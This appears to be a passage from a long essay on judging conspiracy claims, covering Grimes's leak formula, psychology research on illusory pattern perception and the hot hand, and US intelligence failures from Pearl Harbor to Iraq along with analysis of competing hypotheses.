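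The incentives of the people involved matter as much as the inquiry. Pigden calls a conspiracy defectible if its members would risk little and gain a lot by betraying it. If no one has talked, that is strong evidence against a defectible conspiracy, but much weaker evidence against one whose members would be imprisoned or killed for talking. Dentith points out that defectibility can change, for example when a newly elected government would reward a witness. James McCord, one of the Watergate burglars, kept quiet through his trial. In March 1973, facing a long sentence, he wrote to the judge that witnesses had lied and that defendants had been pressured to stay silent.

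### A formula for leaks

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to calculate how long a secret can last in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). If N people know the secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

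Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated; and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He used the lowest estimate, about 4.09 in a million per person per year. At that rate, 30,000 people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for six years, which is roughly the number of people and the duration in the surveillance case.

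For a faked moon landing, he took N to be the 411,000 people who worked for NASA and its contractors at the peak in 1965. The annual chance of a leak, φ, is then 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^411,000, or about 81%, and the chance of exposure passes 95% after about 3.7 years. The formula understates the chance of exposure for such a large group because it treats φ as a rate. Even if a leak within the year were certain, it would give only a 63% chance of one. Adding up each person's risk directly shortens the time to reach 95% to about 1.8 years.

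The result depends almost entirely on N, the number of conspirators. Andrew Wakefield, the former doctor who claimed a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, has promoted a theory that scientists produced fraudulent data about vaccines. Grimes estimated that this would require 25,000 to 50,000 people, and Wakefield replied that it took five. The formula gives an 84% chance of exposure over ten years for 50,000 people and a 0.02% chance for five. Grimes's estimate is too high if it includes every employee of a drug company, since most would know nothing about falsified data, but Wakefield's is too low. Other people would have had to defend the fraud, and five people could not have falsified the studies from several countries that found no link.

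The estimate of p is unreliable too. It comes from three cases, and the FBI case implies a rate about 60 times higher than the one Grimes used. All three secrets came out, and leaving out conspiracies that stayed secret makes leaks look more likely than they are. But Grimes counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency as knowing about the surveillance, and if far fewer did, each of them was more likely to talk than he estimated. The Tuskegee doctors had published their findings in medical journals for decades, so that study was hardly a secret in the ordinary sense. The formula also gives everyone the same independent chance of talking, although organisations divide up information and punish informers. Dentith and Tsapos cite Kurtis Hagen, who argues that the idea of conspiracies being prone to failure rests on questionable generalist assumptions.

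Grimes's model is most useful for working out what a conspiracy theory requires. A faked moon landing would need so many knowing participants that no plausible value of p would make lasting secrecy likely. For a plot among a dozen officials, the formula is almost no help, and whether the plot happened has to be judged from documents and witnesses.

### What the class of a theory is worth

Particularists have continued to criticize generalism. In a July 2026 talk, Dentith and Pigden (2026) argued that any version of generalism strong enough to justify dismissing conspiracy theories is false. They argued that a weaker version, which says only that a theory starts out improbable, may be true but can't justify the dismissive attitude that generalists encourage. In another talk at the same conference, Dentith (2026) argued that generalists must describe particularism accurately before they can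 refute it.

They are right that a low prior is no excuse for ignoring evidence. It is still worth having, because most theories arrive with very little. Suppose one person gives allegations of a certain kind a prior probability of 1 in 10 and another gives them 1 in 1,000. How much this matters depends on the evidence that follows:

| Combined likelihood ratio of the evidence | Starting from 1 in 10 | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
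|---|---|---|
| 3 (a few odd coincidences) | 25% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 (independent witnesses and documents) | 99.9% | 91% |

With weak evidence the two disagree by a factor of more than 80, but with strong evidence both believe the theory. Harris accepts that good evidence can make belief in a conspiracy theory rational, and Dentith accepts that some theories look suspicious before anyone investigates them. Harris and Dentith can therefore agree that a theory's class, if sensibly chosen, may help to set the prior odds but cannot settle the case. "Secret plots involving hundreds of thousands of people" and "officials hiding an embarrassing mistake" are both more informative classes than "conspiracy theories", and the second should have much better odds.

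The remaining disagreement is partly about what sort of society one lives in. Patrick Stokes calls himself a reluctant particularist. *Corresponding Conspiracy Theory Theorists* (Dentith and Stokes, 2024), an exchange of letters, discusses his view that people in a fairly open democracy should treat conspiracy as exceptional, partly so that it stays exceptional. Dentith and other particularists worry more about the conspiracies that such trust would hide. Stokes's reason is moral, and it may be a good one for hesitating before accusing someone, but it doesn't change how often officials conspire.

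## Why people see patterns that are not there

Psychologists have tested whether people who believe conspiracy theories see more patterns in noise, and the results are more mixed than popular accounts suggest. People who dismiss a conspiracy theory often assume that its believers find meaning in anything, and that any pattern those believers report is therefore probably imaginary.

The word for this tendency, apophenia, comes from psychiatry. In 1958 the German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad published a study of early schizophrenia that drew on about 100 soldiers he had examined during the Second World War. The illness often began with a stage he named trema, in which the patient felt that something momentous was about to happen but couldn't tell what. In the next stage, ordinary things such as a stranger's glance suddenly seemed to carry a message for the patient. Conrad called this *Apophänie*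 and described it as seeing connections without reason, with a feeling of abnormal meaningfulness.

Later writers, including the Swiss neuropsychologist Peter Brugger, applied the word "apophenia" to healthy people. PsyPost's *People prone to apophenia are more likely to believe COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2023) uses it for undergraduates who saw things in a small set of noisy images. Someone who rates a series of coin tosses 4 out of 7 for order, when most people would give it a 3, has very little in common with Conrad's patients, who were certain that the world had changed around them. Experimenters usually call what they measure "illusory pattern perception".

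### Coins, paintings and letter strings

Random data contain more clusters than people expect. Ten flips of a fair coin include a run of at least five heads or five tails about 22% of the time. Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, tested whether people who see order in such sequences also believe conspiracy theories. They generated 100 random tosses, divided them into sets of ten, and asked 264 Americans to rate how random or determined each set was. The first set, HTHHHHHHTH, was symmetrical by chance. Participants who thought the tosses were less random believed more in well-known conspiracy theories (a correlation of 0.37) and in an invented one about the energy drink Red Bull (0.44).

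In another of their studies, half of the 214 participants saw abstract geometric paintings by Victor Vasarely and half saw Jackson Pollock's drip paintings. Seeing patterns in the Pollocks correlated with belief in well-known conspiracy theories at 0.36, but seeing them in the Vasarelys did not. This suggests that believers are not simply more inclined to see patterns of every kind. However, nearly everyone saw patterns in the Vasarelys, which left less variation that could correlate with belief.

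The participants also rated how familiar the paintings were. Most had never seen them, but those who claimed more familiarity believed more in conspiracy theories, with a correlation of 0.38. Van Prooijen and colleagues suggest that believers overestimate what they know. Some people may also give higher ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks about, which would make almost any two scales correlate. The Vasarely result suggests this is not the whole explanation, but it could be part of it.

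The evidence that seeing patterns causes conspiracy belief is weaker. People told to look for patterns in coin tosses saw more of them than people who had read that the tosses were random, but they did not believe more conspiracy theories. In a different study, 228 people read an article that either encouraged or discouraged suspicion of the US government. Those who read the suspicious version agreed slightly more with statements such as "Many things that happen in the world are no coincidence" (4.7 out of 7, compared with 4.4). So believing a conspiracy theory may make people see patterns, as well as the reverse. Van Prooijen and colleagues call illusory pattern perception "a central cognitive mechanism" behind conspiracy belief, but these results do not support a claim that strong.

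In 2015, Sebastian Dieguez and colleagues found that people who believed in conspiracy theories were no more likely than others to see design in strings of Xs and Os. The Association for Psychological Science's *Coincidence or Conspiracy?* describes their three studies, in which 107, 123 and 217 participants rated how random 12-character strings looked. A fair coin has the same 1 in 4,096 chance of producing any particular string, so a regular one is suspicious only because a non-random process would produce it more often. Participants seemed to understand this, since they rated XXXXXXXXXOOX as less random than XOOXOXOOOOXX.

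Van Prooijen and colleagues point out that Dieguez's team chose strings of varying complexity instead of generating them at random, so a high score could come from correctly noticing order in the regular strings. They add that many participants were students, among whom such links tend to be weaker. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the result, and neither has been decisively tested.

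### Does losing control make people see patterns?

The best-known explanation for illusory patterns is that people look for order when they feel they lack control. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reported six experiments in support of it. In one, participants recalled a threatening situation that they could or could not control, then looked at ten pictures of randomly scattered dots. Those who recalled lacking control saw images in 2.9 of the pictures on average, compared with 0.9 for the others, and also thought conspiracies more likely in a set of short stories. But this experiment had only about 25 participants, and the other five had between about 30 and 50 each. In one of those five, the difference in non-existent images seen was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

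The experiment's stories also make it hard to tell an illusory pattern from a sensible inference. Mind Hacks' *Feeling out of control sparks magical thinking* (2008) describes one in which three local construction companies raise their prices after their owners spend the same weekend at one bed and breakfast. The owners could have discussed prices there, so a participant who suspects price-fixing may be making a sensible inference, but the experiment counts the suspicion as an illusory pattern.

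Later attempts to make people see illusory patterns by reducing their sense of control have mostly failed. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs and related measures, and overall found no effect. They also found strong evidence that earlier studies were more likely to be published if their results were positive. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, combined published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of −0.05 standard deviations, which is practically zero and opposite to the predicted direction.

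In *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020), six online studies found that making people feel less in control did not change their conspiracy beliefs. But people who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more in conspiracies, with correlations of about −0.2 between control and belief in the first two studies. The experiments may have had no effect because recalling a bad experience for a few minutes is too weak a substitute for real powerlessness. *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2022) reports that people on the losing side of a referendum came to believe more in conspiracies, and that tornado victims came to believe more in conspiracies about the weather. But these events change much more than a person's sense of control, so something else may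 explain the increase in belief.

In *Reasons to Believe*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024) found the same gap when they analysed 279 studies of psychological motives for conspiracy belief, such as the needs for certainty and security. The effects in experiments were roughly half the size of the correlations.

### Reading causes into real patterns

After Argentina's president was diagnosed with cancer, Hugo Chávez, then president of Venezuela, noted that several left-wing Latin American leaders, including himself, had recently had the disease. He said this was hard to explain by the laws of probability and wondered aloud whether the United States had found a way to induce cancer. The Argentine diagnosis turned out to be mistaken. Van der Wal, Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *Suspicious binds*, use the story to argue that coin-toss experiments are an incomplete model of conspiracy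 belief, because conspiracy theories are usually about events that do have causes, and believers may be linking them to the wrong causes.

They therefore gave people real correlations, such as the one between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel Prizes. That correlation is too strong to be chance, but chocolate is very unlikely to be the cause of the prizes. Participants rated three explanations for each correlation: one thing caused the other, it was a coincidence, or a third factor caused both. Among 195 people, belief in conspiracy theories correlated at 0.39 with accepting a direct cause, but at only 0.16 with accepting a third factor. In a second study, with 216 people, the correlation with accepting a direct cause was 0.31, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for education, religiosity, magical thinking and several other traits.

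This is better evidence about systemic claims than anything involving paintings, because it shows people making the mistake that matters in practice, which is accepting a direct link when a common cause would explain the facts. But not every item was absurd. One linked higher incomes to more hospital visits, and richer people may well visit hospitals more because they can afford to.

In the last study, 211 people read about the sudden death of a journalist or the poisoning of a mayor. The researchers varied whether it was one of several recent cases and whether the cases were causally connected:

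| What participants read | Average agreement with a plot, from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|
| An isolated case | 4.1 |
| One of several recent cases | 4.9 |
| The cases are not causally connected | 4.2 |
| The cases are causally connected | 4.9 |

Being told of a connection made participants more inclined to believe in a plot, but the experiment doesn't show that this was a mistake. If several journalists have died and their deaths really are connected, murder becomes a more probable explanation, so the direction in which participants changed their minds was consistent with Bayes' rule. Before they saw the researchers' explanations, only 18 of them had suggested a conspiracy on their own.

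### Separating false alarms from a habit of saying yes

Someone who reports many patterns in noise may be poor at telling patterns from noise, or may just be quick to say they see one. An experiment can distinguish the two if some of its images contain a real pattern. In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, Müller and Hartmann (2023) ran such an experiment online with 723 people.

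Each participant viewed 200 grainy images. Half of the participants said whether each image contained a face, and the other half said whether it contained a house. Half of the first 100 images had a real target under the noise. Before the second 100, the researchers told participants that the share would now be either one in four or three in four. Afterwards everyone filled in questionnaires about paranormal beliefs, general conspiracy mentality (the idea that hidden groups control events) and conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

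| | Paranormal belief | Conspiracy mentality | COVID-19 conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| More false alarms | Yes | Only when three in four images had a target | Only when three in four images had a target |
| Lower sensitivity | Yes | Yes | No clear link |
| More lenient criterion | Yes | No clear link | No clear link |
| Fewer misses | No | No | No |

Believers in the paranormal saw more faces and houses that weren't there, but they did not miss fewer real ones, as they should have if they had merely been readier to say yes. The evidence for conspiracy beliefs is less clear, because believers made more false alarms only after hearing that targets were common. Müller and Hartmann suggest that they may have expected another target because they had just seen so many real ones. Believers of all three kinds were also more confident in their false alarms.

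These effects were all small. A person one standard deviation above average in paranormal belief had about 10% higher odds of a false alarm, which would raise a typical rate of 22% to about 24%. Sensitivity fell by 0.03 for the same increase in belief, compared with a difference of 0.37 between judging faces and judging houses. Few of the participants, who were friends and relatives of psychology students, believed strongly in COVID-19 conspiracies, so the experiment may have missed larger effects among committed believers.

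People who believe conspiracy theories may also decide sooner. Lin (2025) fitted a model of decision-making to people's responses and found that those who scored higher on conspiracy belief needed less evidence before they answered.

### The hot hand

Psychologists can also be wrong about which patterns are illusions. Basketball players and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky compared players' success after hits with their success after misses, in professional games and in a controlled test with college players. They found no reliable difference and concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. It became a standard example of illusory pattern perception, and van Prooijen and colleagues still cite it as one.

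But the test was biased, as the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed in a paper published in 2018. Suppose you flip a fair coin three times and work out what share of the flips that follow a head are also heads. These are the eight equally likely results:

| Flips | Flips that follow a head | Share of those that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0% |
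| HTT | 1 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0% |
| TTH or TTT | 0 | Nothing to count |

The average of the six percentages is about 42%, even though the coin is fair and half of the eight flips that follow a head are heads. The average is below 50% because heads that follow heads are concentrated in a few sequences, and each sequence counts equally. The two heads that follow heads in HHH therefore get no more weight than the one tail that follows a head in HTT.

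The 1985 analysis averaged over players in the same way. For someone who makes half of 100 shots at random, the bias makes the success rate after three hits look about 8 percentage points lower than after three misses. A player who shoots equally well after both therefore shows some sign of a hot hand. In the controlled test, players had done about 3 points better after three hits than after three misses. Miller and Sanjurjo's correction raised this to about 13 points, a substantial difference in basketball.

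The correction only partly restores the case for the hot hand. Games are harder to analyse than controlled tests, because defenders may guard a hot player more closely and he may try harder shots. Fans are probably right that the pattern exists, but they seem to exaggerate it. In the 1985 survey, they guessed that a player who makes half his shots would make 61% after a single hit and 42% after a single miss. That gap is larger than the corrected one for streaks of three.

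### From the believer to the belief

The experiments support a modest link between conspiracy belief and seeing patterns in noise. The link is clearest when people judge what causes what, weak in visual tasks, and absent in the letter-string task. None of the experiments shows that a general habit of seeing patterns causes conspiracy belief. Looking for patterns in coin tosses didn't make people believe more in conspiracies, and reading about a conspiracy made people see slightly more patterns.

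Even if the link between conspiracy mentality and seeing patterns that are not there were firmly established, knowing that a person is prone to conspiracy theories would help little in judging a particular claim they make. In Müller and Hartmann's experiment, when targets were common, the average participant reported seeing a target in roughly 82% of the images that had one and 26% of those that did not, so a report was about 3.2 times as likely when a target was present as when it was absent. For someone one standard deviation higher in conspiracy mentality, the false-alarm rate would be about 29% and this likelihood ratio about 2.8.

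Examining the pattern itself is usually better. Müller and Hartmann noticed that participants reported a target unusually often in two of the images made of pure noise. They looked at the two images, found that the noise had by chance formed what looked like parts of a face, and removed both images from the analysis.

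## What intelligence analysts learned about connecting facts

Intelligence analysts examine uncertain patterns, and governments often publish long accounts of their worst mistakes. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and before al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001, American officials failed to connect facts that pointed towards the attacks. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, analysts connected facts and inferred weapons programmes that did not exist.

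### Pearl Harbor

American codebreakers could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages in 1941, and there were many other warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Hoover Institution lists several from the last few days. On 3 December, Washington learned that Japanese embassies and consulates were to destroy their codes. On 6 December, the FBI in Honolulu saw Japanese consulate staff burning papers. Hours before the attack, an American destroyer spotted a Japanese submarine at the harbour.

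Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, explained the failure to anticipate the attack by distinguishing signals, the facts that pointed to it, from noise, the much larger mass of facts that were irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. Earlier false alarms had made officials less responsive to warnings, and secrecy kept people who had one signal from seeing the others.

Most of the signals were also better evidence of when war would start than of where. Japan would have burned its papers in Honolulu even if it were about to attack only Malaya or the Philippines, so the burning was strong evidence of war but almost no evidence that Hawaii was the target. Officials did expect an attack, but as the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* notes in a comparison with 2001, they thought the most likely targets were in Southeast Asia. They were partly right, because Japan attacked there within hours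 of Pearl Harbor.

If the warnings were obscure at the time, as Wohlstetter argues, officials could have missed them without meaning to. Her account can therefore explain the disaster without the deliberate plot by the President that some people have inferred from the number of warnings.

### 11 September 2001

Noise was also a problem in 2001. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning of a suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings. Suppose one warning in 100,000 is real, and a reviewer recognises it 99% of the time and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. She will still flag about 1,000 false warnings.

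But the government also had a few specific facts about two of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, and different people held them. In January 2000 the CIA had followed Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* traces who knew what after that:

| Fact | Who had it | Who needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mihdhar had an American visa | The CIA, from January 2000 | The FBI, which could have looked for him in the United States |
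| Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | The CIA, from March 2000 | The FBI, for the same reason |
| A planner of the 2000 bombing of the warship USS Cole was at the Kuala Lumpur meeting | The CIA, from January 2001 | FBI agents investigating the bombing |
| Intercepted messages tied Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility | The National Security Agency and an FBI analyst | The same FBI agents, who already knew of the facility |

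On 11 June 2001 several of these people met in New York. The FBI analyst showed the agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur but believed legal restrictions kept her from sharing the intercepts. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about the visa, the flight and the Cole planner. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he didn't volunteer it. He later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

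Another FBI analyst, who was working at the CIA, put the facts together on 21 August and immediately saw what they meant. The request to find Mihdhar went to the New York office a week later, marked "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

Better reasoning would have done little for the agents at the June meeting, who never had the facts to reason about.

### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active programmes. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

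One fault the committee found was layering, in which analysts build one judgement on another without carrying forward the earlier one's uncertainty. If an analyst is 80% sure of one step, 80% sure of the next given the first, and 80% sure of a third given both, the probability that all three are true is about 51%. A reader who sees the first two steps stated as facts will think the probability is 80%.

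The presidential commission that reported in March 2005 described such a chain for chemical weapons. Satellite images showed tanker trucks of a kind that analysts associated with chemical weapons. The analysts inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving such weapons, and from an increase in the activity that it was making more. But the trucks also had ordinary uses. The analysts hadn't realised that the satellites were photographing the sites more often, so the apparent increase may have come from the additional photographs.

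The case that Iraq had biological weapons rested largely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories. He produced nearly 100 reports and later admitted lying. If 100 independent reports each multiplied the odds of a claim by 1.1, together they would multiply them by nearly 14,000. But if a defector in Curveball's position would invent a weapons programme one time in five when there was none, all his reports together could raise the odds at most fivefold.

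Analysts had reasonable grounds to suspect Iraq at the start. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that its nuclear programme was much further along than analysts had believed. Having missed one programme, the analysts were anxious not to miss another, so they needed less evidence to accept that one existed. When they found no weapons, they often took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

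The agencies had made the opposite mistake four years earlier, in 1998, when they reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then did. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) says that anyone tempted to write "there is no evidence" should first ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if the claim were true. In India's case, analysts could not, because a government planning a secret test would hide the evidence. The same question would have helped over Iraq, where inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited suspected sites for months. The longer they searched without result, the less plausible it was that large programmes were just well hidden.

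### Why the right facts stand out afterwards

Readers of these accounts already know how they end. Wohlstetter wrote that after an event a signal is "always crystal clear", but before it the signal is full of conflicting meanings. Psychologists have measured how much difference knowing the outcome makes.

In an experiment that Heuer describes, people read 150 words about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance and a Gurkha victory 21.3%. People who had read that the British won put the chance of a British victory at 57.2%, and people who had read that the Gurkhas won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%. Across six experiments of this kind, with 547 people, believing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its apparent probability.

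Which facts in the description participants judged relevant also depended on the outcome they had read. Asking them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome made little difference. People investigating an intelligence failure are in the same position, because they also know the outcome. After 2003, for example, the government specialists who had thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, not nuclear centrifuges, looked obviously right.

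People misremember their own forecasts too. Researchers asked 119 people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% remembered their estimates as higher than they were for events they believed had happened. Heuer therefore wanted agencies to systematically compare their written estimates with outcomes. This would also count false alarms, which inquiries into disasters tend to leave out.

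### Assumptions, sources and wording

Some of the remedies predate the failures of 2001 and 2003. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the 1980s, told analysts to separate what they knew from what they believed. Douglas MacEachin, who had the same job in the 1990s, read his analysts' published papers and found that about a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument for their conclusions, and another third had a flawed one. He required analysts to state the assumptions on which a conclusion depended.

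Stating an assumption is useful only if someone then questions it. In August 1999, security analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking by al-Qaeda but thought it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Their written reasoning assumed that al-Qaeda wanted to bargain, so anyone who read it could have challenged that assumption. But the 9/11 Commission found that the CIA wrote no assessment of possible hijackings.

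Tracing sources means following each report back to the person who saw what it describes, to find out whether several reports come from the same person. The 2005 commission found that the president's daily briefings on Iraq had repeated the same claims so often that they seemed to have many sources when they had very few. One man appeared to confirm Curveball's story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified him as a fabricator, but his report remained in circulation.

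Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2007, made several of these practices compulsory across the American agencies. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. The current version, from 2015, also fixes what expressions of probability mean:

| Expression | Probability |
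|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Such a scale is necessary because readers interpret the words differently. Heuer noted that "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%.

The directive separates probability, which is how likely an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that estimate is. An analyst with decades of records might judge a coup unlikely and have high confidence in that estimate. Another, relying on one informant whom nobody has checked, might judge it likely but have low confidence. New information should change the second estimate much more easily. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because a reader of "we have high confidence that a coup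 is likely" may think the coup is nearly certain.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) because he thought analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely and then look for evidence that fits it. They may find plenty without noticing that it fits other answers just as well. In ACH, analysts use a table to score each item of evidence against every hypothesis.

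Suppose two undersea data cables break on the same night. An analyst using ACH would work through eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently. Here they are an accident with a ship's anchor, sabotage by a ship, and an undersea landslide.
2. List the evidence and assumptions that bear on them, including things that should have happened and didn't.
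3. Draw a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose among them.
5. Go down each column and try to reject that hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and go back to the original sources for those.
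7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that did badly.
8. Say what future events would change the conclusion, such as another ship from the same owner cutting a cable.

The table might look like this, with a plus for consistent, a minus for inconsistent and two minuses for strongly inconsistent:

| Evidence | Accident | Sabotage | Landslide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cables broke within an hour | + | + | + |
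| A freighter was crossing them at the time | + | + | − |
| The freighter's tracking transponder was off | − | + | − |
| The freighter did not answer radio calls | − | + | − |
| Seismometers recorded no tremor | + | + | −− |
| **Total minuses** | **2** | **0** | **5** |

The timing of the breaks doesn't help an analyst choose among the three explanations if it is equally probable under all of them. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not with which illness. Removing its row keeps a long list of pluses from looking like a strong case.

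But if saboteurs usually cut several cables quickly and accidents usually damage only one, the timing is evidence of sabotage even though its row has a plus in every column. An analyst who deletes that row makes the same mistake as the appeals court in Arvizu, which discarded facts because each had an innocent explanation.

### What the table leaves out

Sabotage is the best explanation by the count of minuses. But suppose that among 100 past breaks of this kind, 90 were accidents, 2 were sabotage and 8 were landslides. The missing tremor nearly rules out a landslide. An accident is then 45 times as likely as sabotage, before considering the freighter's behaviour. If the silent transponder and the unanswered radio are independent, and each is five times as likely under sabotage as under an accident, they reduce the odds in favour of an accident to 45 to 25, which is still a probability of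 about 64%.

The two silences may also have one cause, such as an electrical fault on the bridge that switches off both the transponder and the radio. In that case, the second silence adds almost no evidence to the first, and the odds of an accident are 45 to 5, or a probability of 90%. The ACH table has no row for how common each explanation is, and it doesn't prompt the analyst to ask whether one fact accounts for another, because she marks each item separately.

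Counting only minuses also favours hypotheses about secret plots. A saboteur might turn off the transponder to hide or leave it on to look innocent, so a determined analyst can justify a plus either way. A hypothesis flexible enough to avoid every minus will rank highest, even though it predicted nothing specific.

The marks are coarse. Suppose five facts count mildly against one hypothesis and three count more strongly against another. An analyst who gives each mild fact one minus and each stronger fact two will prefer the first hypothesis, which has 5 minuses to the second's 6. A colleague who reads the facts the same way but reserves two minuses for extreme cases will prefer the second, which then has 3 minuses to the first's 5.

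Heuer suggested an optional refinement that would fix some of this. The analyst writes in each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. If the analyst also adds prior odds and makes each probability take account of the items above it, the table becomes a calculation by Bayes' rule. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies this approach to the decisions before Pearl Harbor. It models when an analyst should warn a leader instead of waiting to learn more, starting from prior probabilities and allowing signals to be correlated.

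### Tests on working analysts

The CIA published Heuer's book in 1999, and after 2004 structured techniques such as ACH became standard in American training. But hardly anyone had tested whether ACH made analysts more accurate. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it. The others had no ACH training until afterwards and could use any method.

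The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. Bayes' rule, with the characteristics treated as independent, gives the tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% respectively, so the man most likely came from the tribe with 30% of the population.

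| | Using ACH | No ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered which clues best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group was more careful in some respects, but it was no better at finding the answer, and more of its members ignored the prior odds. Only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which is more sensible.

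The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The table compares the average error per tribe with that of some simpler answers:

| Answer | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
| Analysts without ACH | 21 |
| All analysts, after correcting the totals to 100% | 15 |
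| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| The tribes' shares of the population | 9.5 |
| Average of all 50 corrected answers | 9 |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH does harm. The correction changes each analyst's numbers as little as possible while making them add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The correction cut the error by about a third, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it by 61% in total. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

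These gains are less impressive than they look, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. Averaging pulls every answer towards 25%, which is not far from the truth in this task. But unlike averaging random numbers, averaging the analysts' answers also brought the order of the four tribes closer to the correct one. Someone who ignored all 12 clues and repeated the population shares would have had nearly the same error as the pooled analysts, but would have named the wrong tribe.

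Researchers have since also questioned whether analysts have the fault ACH was meant to correct. In one study, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets did tasks designed to show how they chose between two hypotheses. About 66% weighed evidence for and against, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. A third of those who relied on contrary evidence did so, but that group had only nine people.

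The layout of the table may matter too. In an experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the hypotheses were in rows than when they were in columns, the layout Heuer recommends. Few participants had analytical training, so working analysts might respond differently.

### The case for keeping ACH

Heuer had already answered part of this criticism. He wrote that the analyst, not the table, must make the decision, and that someone who disagrees with the table's result should look for whatever is missing from it. An analyst who thinks accidents are far more common than sabotage can add that as a row. Heuer also valued the table as a record, because colleagues can use it to find the cell they disagree about. These are real advantages, but he also claimed that ACH increases the odds of getting the right answer,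 and the British experiment did not support that.

Defenders can also say that the task was unrealistic, since analysts rarely know the exact frequency of every clue. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are harder, with unreliable sources and missing evidence, and that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. This is a good answer as far as weighing evidence goes.

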